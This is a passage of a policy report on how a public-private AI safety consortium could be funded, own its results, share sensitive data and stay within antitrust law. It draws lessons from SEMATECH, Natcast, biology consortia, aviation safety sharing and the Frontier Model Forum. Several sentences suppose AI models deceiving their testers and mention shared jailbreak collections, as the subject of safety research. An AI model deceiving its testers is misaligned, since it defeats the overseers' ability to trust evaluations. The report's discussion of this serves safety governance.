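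A hypothetical consortium shows how much the accounting matters. The government gives it $100 million in cash, and an AI company gives it $100 million in credits, valued at list price. The credits work only on the company's own systems and expire after a year. Researchers use only $70 million of them.

If the company serves these researchers on machines that would otherwise stand idle, each list-price dollar of credits might cost it 30 cents, and the whole gift would cost it $21 million. The researchers might have bought equivalent computing from a competitor for 60 cents on the dollar, so the credits they used were worth $42 million to them.

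The gift costs the company more when computing is scarce. If it has to turn away customers who would have paid 80 cents on the dollar, it loses $56 million in sales. Conditions in late 2026 may be closer to this case, because demand for the largest cloud companies' computing exceeds supply. 凤凰网 notes that nobody has explained how the Genesis Mission's donors will reserve capacity for scientists. A donor short of computing has good reason to offer researchers its least convenient hours.

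| How to value the credits | Company's contribution | Company's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| List price of all credits | $100 million | 50% |
| List price of credits used | $70 million | 41% |
| Cost to a company that turns customers away | $56 million | 36% |
| Saving to the researchers | $42 million | 30% |
| Cost to a company with idle machines | $21 million | 17% |

The first method can give a company influence it has not paid for. If the government matches credits at list price, a company with idle machines attracts $4.76 of public cash for every dollar it actually spends. If the consortium allocates board votes by contribution, the company gets half the votes while bearing about a sixth of the actual cost.

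Some of the public cash may also return to the donor. After a year, the researchers will have written their software for the company's systems and may prefer to keep using them. If they spend $20 million of the government's cash on those systems at list price, and providing the service costs the company $6 million, the company makes a $14 million profit. That reduces the net cost of its original $100 million gift to $7 million.

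For safety research, the limits on where credits can be spent may matter more than their price. Credits for one developer's models pay for tests of those models, but a team that wants to compare them with a rival's needs cash. The credits also expire every year, so researchers halfway through a three-year study need the company to renew them, which makes it awkward to publish a damaging result. Once a company has paid cash into a common fund, it has no such hold over a particular team.

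Nvidia's pledge of computing to British researchers raises these questions for AI safety. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company will provide $250 million of computing over five years, or about $50 million a year. Imperial College and research programmes led by Oxford University and University College London will take part. They will study the safety of AI agents, the security of open models and defences against real-world threats.

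At face value, Nvidia's gift of $50 million a year is more than half the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. But the gift is computing capacity, so the universities will have to find salaries elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving considers people scarcer than funding in this field. British cloud companies are to supply the computing, but Nvidia had not settled which ones, or on what terms, when it made the pledge. The real cost to Nvidia will depend largely on those terms. If it pays the cloud companies market rates, the gift could cost it close to $250 million. If they donate spare capacity in return for discounts on chips, it could cost much less.

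Access to an unreleased model is even harder to price because nobody sells it. Providing it may take the developer only some staff time and security precautions, yet it may be worth more to a safety researcher than any amount of computing. A developer that could count access as a contribution might assign it almost any value and pay that much less in cash. It would be simpler to make access a condition of membership without assigning it a dollar value.

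Computing is different, because safety researchers do need it and a consortium would otherwise have to buy it. The European rule is a reasonable way to count it, crediting the donor with its audited costs after researchers have used the computing. Auditors would still have to decide how much of the chips' purchase price to include. Even so, a consortium that used this rule and listed the result separately from cash would avoid the worst distortions, especially if only cash earned votes and matching funds.

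### How Natcast lost $7.4 billion

Public funding can also fail, and the most expensive recent example is in computer chips. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for chip research and required the US Commerce Department to create a National Semiconductor Technology Center, run as a public-private consortium. Officials chose to put the centre under a new nonprofit, Natcast, and awarded Natcast $7.4 billion in agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025.

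Natcast's planners hoped it would last for decades. According to *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025), some modelled it on the Belgian centre IMEC, which started in 1984 entirely on government money before industry took over most of the cost. Natcast registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members and planned three research facilities, but it had no time to make a similar shift to industry funding, and virtually all its money still came from the Commerce Department.

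The Biden administration signed the main agreement with Natcast on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. On paper, the agreement gave Natcast about as much protection from a change of government as a contract could. It entitled Natcast to advance payments every year and at certain milestones. It also omitted the usual clause that lets the government end a contract at its convenience, as the Department of Commerce later complained.

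The protection did not work. Zhang's sources, who had overseen Natcast or sat on its board, said the department's new leaders withheld approvals from the start, delaying research awards and plans for the facilities. In August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (2025) told Natcast's chief executive that the agreement was void. Federal law forbids agencies to create corporations to act for them without specific authorisation from Congress, which Lutnick argued Natcast never had. The Justice Department supported him, although it had informally advised the previous administration that the plan was lawful.

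Natcast laid off its employees and shut down in September 2025. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department recovered most of what it had already paid, but $64.1 million had gone to third parties for leases and other costs of closing down. The rest of the $7.4 billion stayed with the government, so the consortium lost far more than the taxpayer did. GAO also reports that at least two years of planning were lost.

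The department has since changed how it uses chip research money. It now plans to run the centre itself and published a new charter in April 2026. A month later, officials had not contacted the defence and energy departments or the National Science Foundation about taking part. By mid-July the department had made three new awards worth $900 million to individual companies, which agreed to give the government shares in return. It had also announced nine preliminary awards for quantum computing, worth about $2 billion, on similar terms.

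GAO found no public explanation of how these awards fit the research programmes that Congress had ordered. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, objected that the quantum awards went beyond what the law allowed, according to Optics & Photonics News. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to draw up a detailed plan for the centre.

Natcast's legal foundation was weak, and no clause in the agreement could fix that. The European partnerships rest on regulations that create each body and set its funding, so a hostile official could not declare them void by letter. An American AI safety consortium would need Congress to authorise the operating organisation by name, or at least to permit the department to create one. Such a law would remove the argument used to close Natcast, though it would not guarantee annual funding.

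Natcast could not survive the legal defeat because it depended on one funder. SEMATECH outlived its subsidy because its members were already paying substantial dues. Natcast's members had contributed mostly time, and a former Commerce official told Zhang that many would probably refuse to engage with a replacement. Natcast also hadn't gained much independence in exchange for the risk, since the Commerce Department could veto any of its programmes.

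Credits would make an AI consortium more fragile in the same way. If the government withdrew from the invented consortium above, its researchers would still have computing on one company's systems, but no money for salaries and no way to test a rival's models. If the company had paid $50 million of its share in cash, the consortium could keep some of its staff while it looked for another funder.

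## Who owned the results?

A consortium has to decide who may use the research it pays for. If only members can use it, the public has helped to buy them a private advantage, but releasing it to everyone at once gives companies less reason to pay dues. SEMATECH and the Innovative Medicines Initiative settled this in different ways, and two biology consortia made all their results freely available. The SNP Consortium catalogued markers in human DNA, and the Structural Genomics Consortium works out the shapes of proteins.

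| Consortium | Who could use a result | When | At what price |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, original rules | Members and the Defense Department, then other American firms | Outsiders waited two years for knowledge and one year for equipment | Nothing beyond dues for members, a small royalty for others; equipment sold separately |
| SEMATECH, after 1991 | Anyone who bought the equipment | Members could buy six to nine months early | The price of the machine |
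| SNP Consortium | Anyone | About three months after discovery | Free |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Anyone | When the work was finished | Free |
| Innovative Medicines Initiative | Project partners, and outsiders for research | Outsiders waited until the project ended | Free within the project, otherwise a "fair and reasonable" or negotiated fee |

### Why SEMATECH gave up its exclusive rights

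SEMATECH's founders wanted members to get something that outsiders did not. Irwin and Klenow report that the original by-laws gave members an exclusive licence to SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for one year. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH* made an exception for the government, giving it the right to use SEMATECH's intellectual property, trade secrets and technical data. *SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer, 1989) mentions secrecy measures including encrypted data and a poster at headquarters that read "Loose Lips Sink Chips".

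The one-year sales ban hurt the equipment suppliers, which were not members. SEMATECH usually covered 20% to 40% of the cost of a joint project, according to Mayer, and the supplier paid the rest. Suppliers had to release a new generation of equipment about every three years, GAO reported in 1990, so the ban took up about a third of the time they had to earn their money back.

The ban also closed off a good part of the market. Members had about 80% of American chip-making capacity, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), and American customers bought about 90% of what these suppliers sold. If purchases were proportional to capacity, members made up 72% of a typical supplier's market and the ban covered the other 28%. Most suppliers were small, and a customer that could not buy the new machine might buy a Japanese one instead.

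Many suppliers would not sign on SEMATECH's terms. Their association wrote that intellectual property had "proved an insurmountable barrier" to starting development contracts in 1988, and by the end of June 1989 SEMATECH had only three such contracts. It had begun to negotiate rights case by case, depending on who paid and how strong the supplier was. Fourteen more followed in the second half of the year. Mayer thought the new flexibility might have mattered more than a reorganisation at the same time.

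SEMATECH suspended the sales ban in late 1991, after fierce criticism from equipment makers and non-members. By then it had made the survival of American suppliers one of its two main objectives, and stopping them from selling machines worked against that. It also dropped the two-year licence, which had probably become less valuable because so much of SEMATECH's knowledge now reached chip makers built into equipment.

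Members kept the right to buy new equipment six to nine months before anyone else. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned GAO that outsiders would free-ride unless membership brought specific advantages. The ten non-members that GAO interviewed reported little or no benefit, but GAO published their answers less than a year after the ban ended, which was too soon to test the warning. Most members kept paying after the federal subsidy stopped in 1996, which is stronger evidence that a short head start and a say in the research seem to have been enough for them.

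SEMATECH still filed about fifteen patent applications a year in the mid-1990s. According to Semiconductor Digest, it had used its patents only defensively, meaning it held them to protect its members' freedom to use the technology and did not sue anyone or charge royalties.

### How the SNP Consortium used patent filings against patents

The SNP Consortium used the same defence on behalf of everyone. A SNP, or single nucleotide polymorphism, is a place where one letter of DNA differs between people. Researchers use SNPs as markers to find genes that contribute to disease. In 1999, ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, set out to map them. The companies contributed $25 million and the charity $20 million, according to California Healthline's *10 Drug Companies, British Trust Join Forces*. No government took part, so it was not strictly a public-private consortium,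 but the charity played a role similar to a government's.

The drug companies wanted to sell medicines, and they feared that biotechnology firms such as Celera Genomics would patent the markers and charge for their use. Simple publication gives some protection, because nobody can patent something that is already public. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, explains why the consortium chose a slower method:

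1. Researchers found a marker, and the consortium filed a patent application that described it. The filing fixed a date.
2. The consortium kept the marker secret while researchers worked out its position in the genome.
3. About three months after finding the marker, the consortium released it to members and non-members at the same time.
4. It converted the application into a "statutory invention registration", a document that gave up the right to a patent but still counted against later applicants from the original filing date.

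Suppose the consortium filed a patent application on a marker in January and published the marker in April. A company that discovered the same marker in February could not patent it, even though the consortium had not yet published.

The delay kept unmapped markers away from rivals. A marker is much more useful once its position is known, and the consortium feared that a company could take an unmapped marker, map it and patent the result. Secrecy also left rivals unsure which markers were still worth pursuing. But researchers who needed markers immediately had to buy them from private collections. The publicly funded Human Genome Project instead expected its researchers to release new sequences within 24 hours. Eisenberg notes that this helped Celera, which could add the public data to its own.

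By August 2000 the SNP Consortium had released 296,990 markers, according to BioCentury's *SNP Consortium releases data set* (2000). Nobody can tell from that number how many patents the consortium prevented, because other groups were publishing markers too.

A related project, the International HapMap Consortium, tried a licence instead. The Sanger Institute's *International HapMap Consortium Releases All Data to the Public* (2004) explains that researchers who wanted the detailed data had to click to agree that they would not stop others from using it and would share it only with people who had also agreed. The licence was free, but it kept the data out of any database that people could open without signing up.

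Eisenberg also observes that companies that praise openness are often behind their competitors. The SNP Consortium started after several private efforts were well under way, and its members had more to lose from other companies' patents than to gain from their own.

### Public answers to private questions

The Structural Genomics Consortium went further and ruled out patents on its work. It began in the early 2000s with money from the Wellcome Trust, Canadian public bodies and the drug company GSK, and other drug companies joined later. Its laboratories determine the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Chemists use these structures to design drugs that fit the proteins. The consortium puts each structure in a public database, and the companies that fund the work get no early access.

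In return, the companies influence which proteins the laboratories study. Each funder nominates proteins in confidence, and the consortium combines the nominations into one list that it does not publish. A company can therefore get a structure it wants without its competitors learning who asked for it or why, though they can use the structure too once it is published.

The consortium published more than a thousand structures in roughly its first decade. It also helps make chemical probes, small molecules that block a particular protein so that researchers can see what the protein does. The best known is JQ1, which the consortium's Oxford laboratory and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute described in 2010. Dana-Farber sent it freely to other laboratories, and within a few years several companies were testing drugs of the same kind in patients. JQ1 was not solely responsible for those trials,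 because GSK also published a similar molecule from its own research in 2010. Although Dana-Farber had shared JQ1 freely, it later sought patents on JQ1 and related molecules.

Some academics disliked the secret list. A university laboratory could spend years on a protein without knowing that a much larger group was about to publish its structure. Comparable American programmes made their lists public. Critics of large structure programmes in general argued that judging them by the number of structures they produce rewards work on easy proteins. Letting companies nominate proteins confidentially partly answers that complaint, since they have little reason to nominate a protein merely because it is easy. But it also lets them set part of the research agenda without outsiders knowing which part.

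### What each partner brought with it

Rules about new results do not settle what happens to knowledge that a partner already had. AT&T lent SEMATECH its process for making a type of memory chip, and SEMATECH used it to get its factory running. But AT&T considered the technology proprietary, so SEMATECH could not pass the detailed process data to other members. SEMATECH's chief operating officer told auditors that improving the process further would not benefit those members, according to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989). Such caution was not always necessary, since GAO found that members later discovered that they had been protecting similar trade secrets from one another in many cases.

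The Innovative Medicines Initiative, which combined EU cash for universities with drug companies' own research, wrote the distinction into its policy. "Background" was what a participant brought to a project, and the participant kept it. "Foreground" was what the project produced, and it belonged to whoever had produced it. The right to use either one depended on the purpose:

- To carry out the project, partners could use each other's background and foreground free of charge.
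- For other research, partners could use the foreground, and any background they needed for it, on "fair and reasonable" terms. Outsiders could ask for similar access after the project ended.
- To sell the foreground itself as a product, a company had to negotiate with the owner, which could refuse.

Universities objected to the second of these rights. Suppose a university brings a patented blood test to a project, and the project shows that the test detects liver damage early. A drug company could use the test in clinical trials of its new medicine. Because the company is selling the medicine and not the test, this counts as research, and the university must allow it for a reasonable fee. The university might have earned more by selling one company exclusive rights or by starting its own company. In 2010 the League of European Research Universities, which represents some of the continent's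 largest universities, complained publicly that the terms favoured industry.

The companies also had a case, because if every owner could refuse access after a project ended, one university could block the use of results that a dozen partners had paid for. But in practice the rule favored drug companies, which run far more clinical trials than universities do. A university could have a valuable patent excluded before the project began, but this required good lawyers and a fair guess about what the research would find.

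### Alignment methods

An alignment method does the most good if every frontier developer uses it, including those that paid nothing. SEMATECH's founders tried to prevent this kind of free-riding, but in alignment research it is close to the goal. The Structural Genomics Consortium's rule therefore suits most alignment methods. Under that rule, the consortium publishes results when they are ready, claims no patents and gives members no early access. Publication would also stop a developer from patenting the same method later.

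Confidential nomination could also be useful. A developer that notices its unreleased model deceiving testers may not want to tell its rivals, but it could ask a consortium to study that kind of deception in openly available models. To limit the influence this gives companies, the consortium could reserve part of its budget for independent proposals and publish how much it spent on those and on company nominations.

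Some alignment methods also make better products, and members would probably ask for a head start on those. A head start of six to nine months was a fraction of a generation of chip equipment, but it can be a whole generation of AI models. Outsiders' models would be less safe during that time, and public money would be helping to keep them that way. Methods that improve products need little subsidy, so a consortium would do better to leave them to the developers. If it can't tell in advance which methods will sell, it should agree, before anyone knows who would gain from secrecy, to publish all of them. Developers that are behind will find this easier to accept than the leader will.

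Eisenberg points out that in a race between a group that publishes and one that keeps secrets, the secretive group always knows at least as much. A developer could combine a consortium's published methods with its own unpublished ones and stay ahead. That is acceptable if the result is a safer model, but less so if the methods mainly make models more capable.

Research on how safeguards fail needs more care, because describing a failure can show attackers how to cause it. Software security has a workable custom in which researchers tell the company about a flaw privately and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days. This works less well for models that anyone can download, since old copies stay in use and nobody can repair them all. For those models, a consortium might publish the defence and withhold the working attack indefinitely.

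### Safety test sets

Publishing a safety test can make its scores misleading. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests and a model refuses 700 of them, for a score of 70%. If 400 of the requests then get into the next model's training data, that model may learn to refuse all 400 while still refusing only 70% of the rest. It would then score 82% but be no safer on new requests. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect training data from the web in bulk.

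SEMATECH's rule of early access for members would be even worse than publication for an AI test, because it would give the questions to the companies whose models are being tested. A licence like HapMap's could require users to promise not to train on the questions, but that promise would be hard to enforce because outsiders rarely see what a developer's training data contain.

The SNP Consortium's combination of a fixed date and delayed release fits better. A consortium could publish its scoring rules and 100 sample requests and keep the other 900 secret. A model that did much better on the samples than on the secret requests would probably have learned the samples. The consortium could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full set, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single character. When the consortium retired the test and released the requests, anyone could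 use the fingerprint to check that they were unchanged, much as a patent filing proved what the SNP Consortium had known in January.

Keeping a test secret also prevents outside researchers from finding bad questions, so errors may last until the test is retired. A consortium could let a few independent reviewers read all the questions under a confidentiality agreement. Some questions, such as detailed ones about making biological weapons, should stay secret even after the test is retired.

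### Findings about a named model

Under the European split, a developer's model would be its background, and the testers would own their findings about the model's behaviour. Ownership would not guarantee publication, because the developer could argue, as AT&T did about its chip process, that the details were proprietary. The contract should therefore specify, before testing starts, what counts as confidential. The list could reasonably include training methods and the model's internal parameters, but it should not include the model's behaviour.

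The developer has a good claim to see a finding first, because only it can fix the model. But it should have a deadline and no power to block publication. After the deadline, the consortium could publish which model it tested, what went wrong, how serious it was and whether the developer had fixed it. It could share the exact steps for causing the failure only with other developers and government testers that need to check their own systems.

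Leaving out the name, as the Structural Genomics Consortium does with its nominations, would defeat the purpose. If a report reveals only that one of five models helped with a cyberattack, customers can't avoid that model, and the four developers whose models passed come under suspicion. The name can be left out if the developer abandons the model because of the finding before anyone has used it. Customers then have nothing to avoid, and other developers can learn from the failure without knowing whose it was.

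## How have rivals shared sensitive data, and what does competition law allow?

SEMATECH and the medicines partnerships mostly shared what their members had produced together. But individual companies hold some of the most useful safety data, such as an airline's records of near misses or an AI developer's log of prompts that defeated its safeguards. Sharing these records can embarrass a company, help its rivals or attract a regulator's attention. Airlines, Alzheimer's researchers and drug companies have each found a way to pool sensitive data, and their methods differ mainly in who can see it.

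### How airlines pool their near misses

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) began in 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, pays for it, and the nonprofit research organisation MITRE runs it. More than 40 airlines take part, and together they operate nearly all US airline flights.

Airlines contribute readings from flight recorders, such as speed, altitude and engine power, and reports in which pilots and other staff describe their own mistakes. Staff who report an honest mistake are generally safe from punishment, and the FAA may not use the recorder data to penalise anyone except for crimes or deliberate acts. MITRE combines the airlines' data and reports with radar tracks, weather records and reports from air traffic controllers.

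MITRE's analysts work with data from every airline, but each airline sees only its own record and a combined figure for the others. An airline might learn that its pilots approach a certain runway too fast more often than average, but not which airline does best. The FAA gets combined results without the airlines' names. This protection also limits how the FAA can use the data. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2013 that FAA inspectors had little access to ASIAS when overseeing airlines.

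The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) turns such findings into agreed changes. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed it in the late 1990s to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years. Its working groups study a type of accident, list possible fixes and estimate how much risk each would remove, so that the team can compare them. For example, if crashes into high ground account for 20% of the risk, a warning device would prevent half of them, and airlines fit it to 90% of their aircraft, the device removes 9% of the total risk (20% × 50% × 90%). Members carry out the fixes they adopt, mostly without a legal order, and the team tracks their progress.

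The FAA says the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. It credits CAST, together with new aircraft, new regulations and other work. ASIAS started only in 2007, so it can explain almost none of the drop.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from CAST. The major US airlines all took part, so there was no comparison group, and the FAA made some of the fixes compulsory, including terrain-warning equipment. Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has calculated that the global risk of dying on a flight has roughly halved every decade since the late 1960s. Had the United States followed that trend, its risk in 2008 would have been half its 1998 level, but it was 17%. CAST may explain part of the difference, but the comparison rests on very few crashes. No passenger died in a US airline crash in 2007 or 2008, but one crash near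 Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009.

US airlines went almost sixteen years without another crash on that scale. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. The FAA already had the data and could have found the pattern before the collision.

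### Open brain scans and hidden compounds

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative shared its data with every qualified researcher. It began in 2004 with about $60 million for five years, roughly two-thirds of it from NIH and the rest from drug companies and nonprofits. About 800 older volunteers, some healthy and some with memory problems, had regular brain scans, memory tests and blood tests at more than 50 sites in the United States and Canada.

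The sites sent their results to a central database, which released them to approved researchers after quality checks. A scientist at a company that had paid nothing could apply on the same terms as anyone else, after promising not to try to identify the volunteers. Neither the sponsors nor the scientists who ran the study got early access. A committee decided who could have blood and spinal fluid samples, because those run out.

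Researchers have since published several thousand papers that use the data. Later studies adopted the initiative's scanning procedures, and drug companies used its measurements to plan how many patients a trial needed and which ones to enrol. But nobody has measured how much sooner any treatment arrived because of these uses. The companies also had fairly little to lose from openness, since the data came from volunteers and revealed nothing about the companies' own drugs.

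Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis, joined MELLODDY to build a better model for predicting how chemical compounds behave in the body. Each had decades of secret test results to train it on, which it would never have published. Together, the companies' data covered more than 21 million compounds and 2.6 billion measurements. The project ran from 2019 to 2022 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative and cost about €18 million.

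Each company kept its data, trained a copy of the model on its own records, and sent out only the changes that the training made to the shared part of the model. A technique called secure aggregation hid even those changes. Suppose company A's training would raise one number in the model by 3 and company B's would raise it by 5. The two companies agree on a secret number, say 40, which A adds to its change and B subtracts. A sends 43, B sends −35, and the central server can calculate only the total, 8. With two companies, each could subtract its own change from the total to find the other's, but with ten, each can find only the sum of the other nine. Each company also kept the last part of its model private, so the others did not learn which tests it had run.

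All ten companies got better predictions than they could from their own data alone, though the gains were modest. The project reported a typical improvement of about 4% in sorting compounds into active and inactive ones. The model's ability to make confident predictions about new types of compound rose by about 10%. Adding data kept helping, but by less each time. The project was too short to show whether better predictions led to better medicines.

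AI developers could use the same technique to train a shared detector of dangerous requests without showing one another their users' conversations. The technique would be of little use for safety evaluations, because secure aggregation is designed to hide who contributed what, and the public needs to know which model failed.

### What American law protects

Rivals that share data must also comply with competition law, called antitrust law in the United States. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how it applies to AI developers. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they normally treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict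 output, and companies can't defend these by showing that they did some good.

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because it worried that legal uncertainty was discouraging joint research. In 1993 it extended the law to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A further amendment in 2004 covered organisations that write technical standards, according to the Justice Department. The Act gives companies three kinds of protection:

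- Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research that the Act covers, so they can't condemn it per se.
- People who bring a frivolous case may have to pay the companies' legal fees.
- People who win a case can recover only their actual losses, instead of the usual three times their losses.

To get the last protection, the companies must register their venture by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, within 90 days of signing their agreement. The Justice Department then publishes a notice describing the venture and naming its members. If a court later found that a research venture had illegally cost its customers $50 million, the customers could normally recover $150 million, but if the venture had registered the conduct in question, they would get $50 million plus interest and legal costs.

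Flamm and Wang describe this as a partial exemption from antitrust law. The exemption is rather small, because the government can still sue a registered consortium and a court can still order it to stop. Ordinary antitrust law also still applies to several activities that the Act excludes from its definition of a joint venture. These include agreeing on who will sell to which customers or how members will market their existing products, and exchanging information about prices, costs or sales unless the research reasonably requires it.

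Felstead thinks most joint safety work would probably be lawful even without special protection. Designing tests together, attacking each other's models to find weaknesses and comparing reliability measurements all look like research under the Act. But the rule of reason applies only to people "making or performing a contract", so developers that exchange results informally may have weaker protection than those that sign an agreement.

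The greater danger is sharing commercial information along with the technical data. A safety tester may need to know when a developer plans to release a model, but if rivals learn the date, they can adjust their own plans. Felstead adds that seeing an unreleased model might itself reveal commercial information. A consortium could handle this as the airlines did, by having each developer give its models and release dates to a neutral operator that shares only the safety findings with the other members.

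### Few official answers in 2026

American companies used to have official guidance on working with competitors. Under guidelines from 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission presumed a collaboration was lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market. They also presumed joint research was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and they were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

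Restoring the old guidelines would do little for a consortium that included most frontier developers, because it would almost certainly exceed 20% of the market and might leave fewer than three comparable research efforts outside it. The consortium could instead describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter", in which the department explains how it would probably respond. A favourable letter would be reassuring, but customers could still sue, and private parties bring most American antitrust cases.

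The European Union has more detailed rules. A regulation that took effect in July 2023 and runs until 2035 automatically exempts many joint research agreements. Competitors qualify if they together hold no more than 25% of the relevant market when they sign and all get full access to the final results. The agreement loses its exemption if the companies also fix prices or, with some exceptions, limit output or sales. They may not forbid one another to do independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the project is over.

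The largest AI developers would probably exceed the 25% limit, depending on how regulators define the market. Their consortium could still be legal, but its members would have to assess for themselves whether the benefits outweighed the harm to competition, and defend their assessment if the European Commission challenged it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers three subjects, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Members can tell one another about weaknesses in their models, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around safeguards), and about people trying to break into or manipulate models. They can also report that a model has a dangerous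 ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting on its own.

The agreement also limits what a member may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a briefing from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including safety research, testing and improving safeguards. A company that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival could therefore use it to test and repair its own model, but not to advertise the rival's weak safeguards.

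The Frontier Model Forum's first account of the results, its February 2026 *Progress Update*, reports that members had shared information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and advice on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The update does not give the number of items that members shared, the number of weaknesses they repaired or how long repairs took.

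The forum planned to invite other frontier developers to take part. In May it was still exploring how to share information with governments, whereas the aviation scheme has included governments from the start.

| | ASIAS and CAST | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | More than 40 airlines, with manufacturers, unions and government agencies | Six AI companies |
| What they share | Routine flight data and staff reports of mistakes | Selected weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities |
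| Government's role | Pays for ASIAS, helps to direct it and sees combined results | No part yet in the exchange between members |
| Limits on use | Safety only, with protection from most penalties | Nine safety purposes |
| What the public can see | Agreed safety fixes and national accident figures, but not airlines' data | General descriptions of what members shared |

The most important difference is that airlines contribute records of ordinary flights as well as problems. If MITRE finds 200 dangerously fast approaches to a runway, it can also count the safe ones and calculate whether the danger is growing. The forum's members share problems they have noticed and chosen to report, so a rise in shared jailbreaks could mean that models had become easier to attack, or that companies were searching harder or had become more willing to share.

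Both schemes keep companies' data confidential, but the public has other evidence about airline safety. When an airliner crashes, everyone finds out, and a separate public agency investigates and publishes its findings. People can therefore judge whether flying is getting safer without seeing the data in ASIAS. If an AI model deceives its testers during a developer's internal tests, the public may never find out. Confidential sharing can still help developers repair their models, but it needs to come with some public measure of the results. The forum could begin by publishing, without naming anyone, how many weaknesses members had shared and what fraction of members had fixed each one within 90 days.

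Rivals sometimes tolerate more openness than this. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published what they found. Felstead points out that they tested only models that were already public. That probably made the exchange easier, since neither company had to reveal an unreleased product to its competitor.

### Agreements to slow down

Sharing a test result is legally much safer than agreeing on what to do about it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). But if competitors agree among themselves to stop developing or selling products, a court may treat the agreement as an ordinary restriction of output.

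Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the law to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers look for dangerous abilities in each new model. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone has investigated and made them safe. The legal risk depends on what makes the other developers stop:

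| Why the other developers stop | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They have signed a contract with one another | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each has signed a contract with the same auditor, which tells them when to stop | Uncertain, because one company's failure still restricts another's output |
| A law requires them to stop | None, if they are only obeying the law |

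Registration under the 1984 Act would be unlikely to help, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. Felstead also points out that a private pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm promises, check on each other and punish cheating, but that each of these is also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

Good intentions may not be a defence either. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise. AI developers could reply that a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought their products, a harm that competition for customers does little to prevent. Felstead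 thinks a court might be sympathetic, but a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation before a court decided.

Public talk of a pause has already led to a lawsuit. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging that this was an illegal agreement (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They may struggle to show that an essay and some approving replies amounted to an agreement, since courts do not treat similar behaviour by rivals as illegal on its own.

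Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which was still under negotiation, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. A 2015 law set a precedent by letting companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Felstead supports a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models.

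Exempting an agreement to slow development is far less popular. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. The head of the FTC questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggesting it worries that established companies would use an exemption to keep out new ones.

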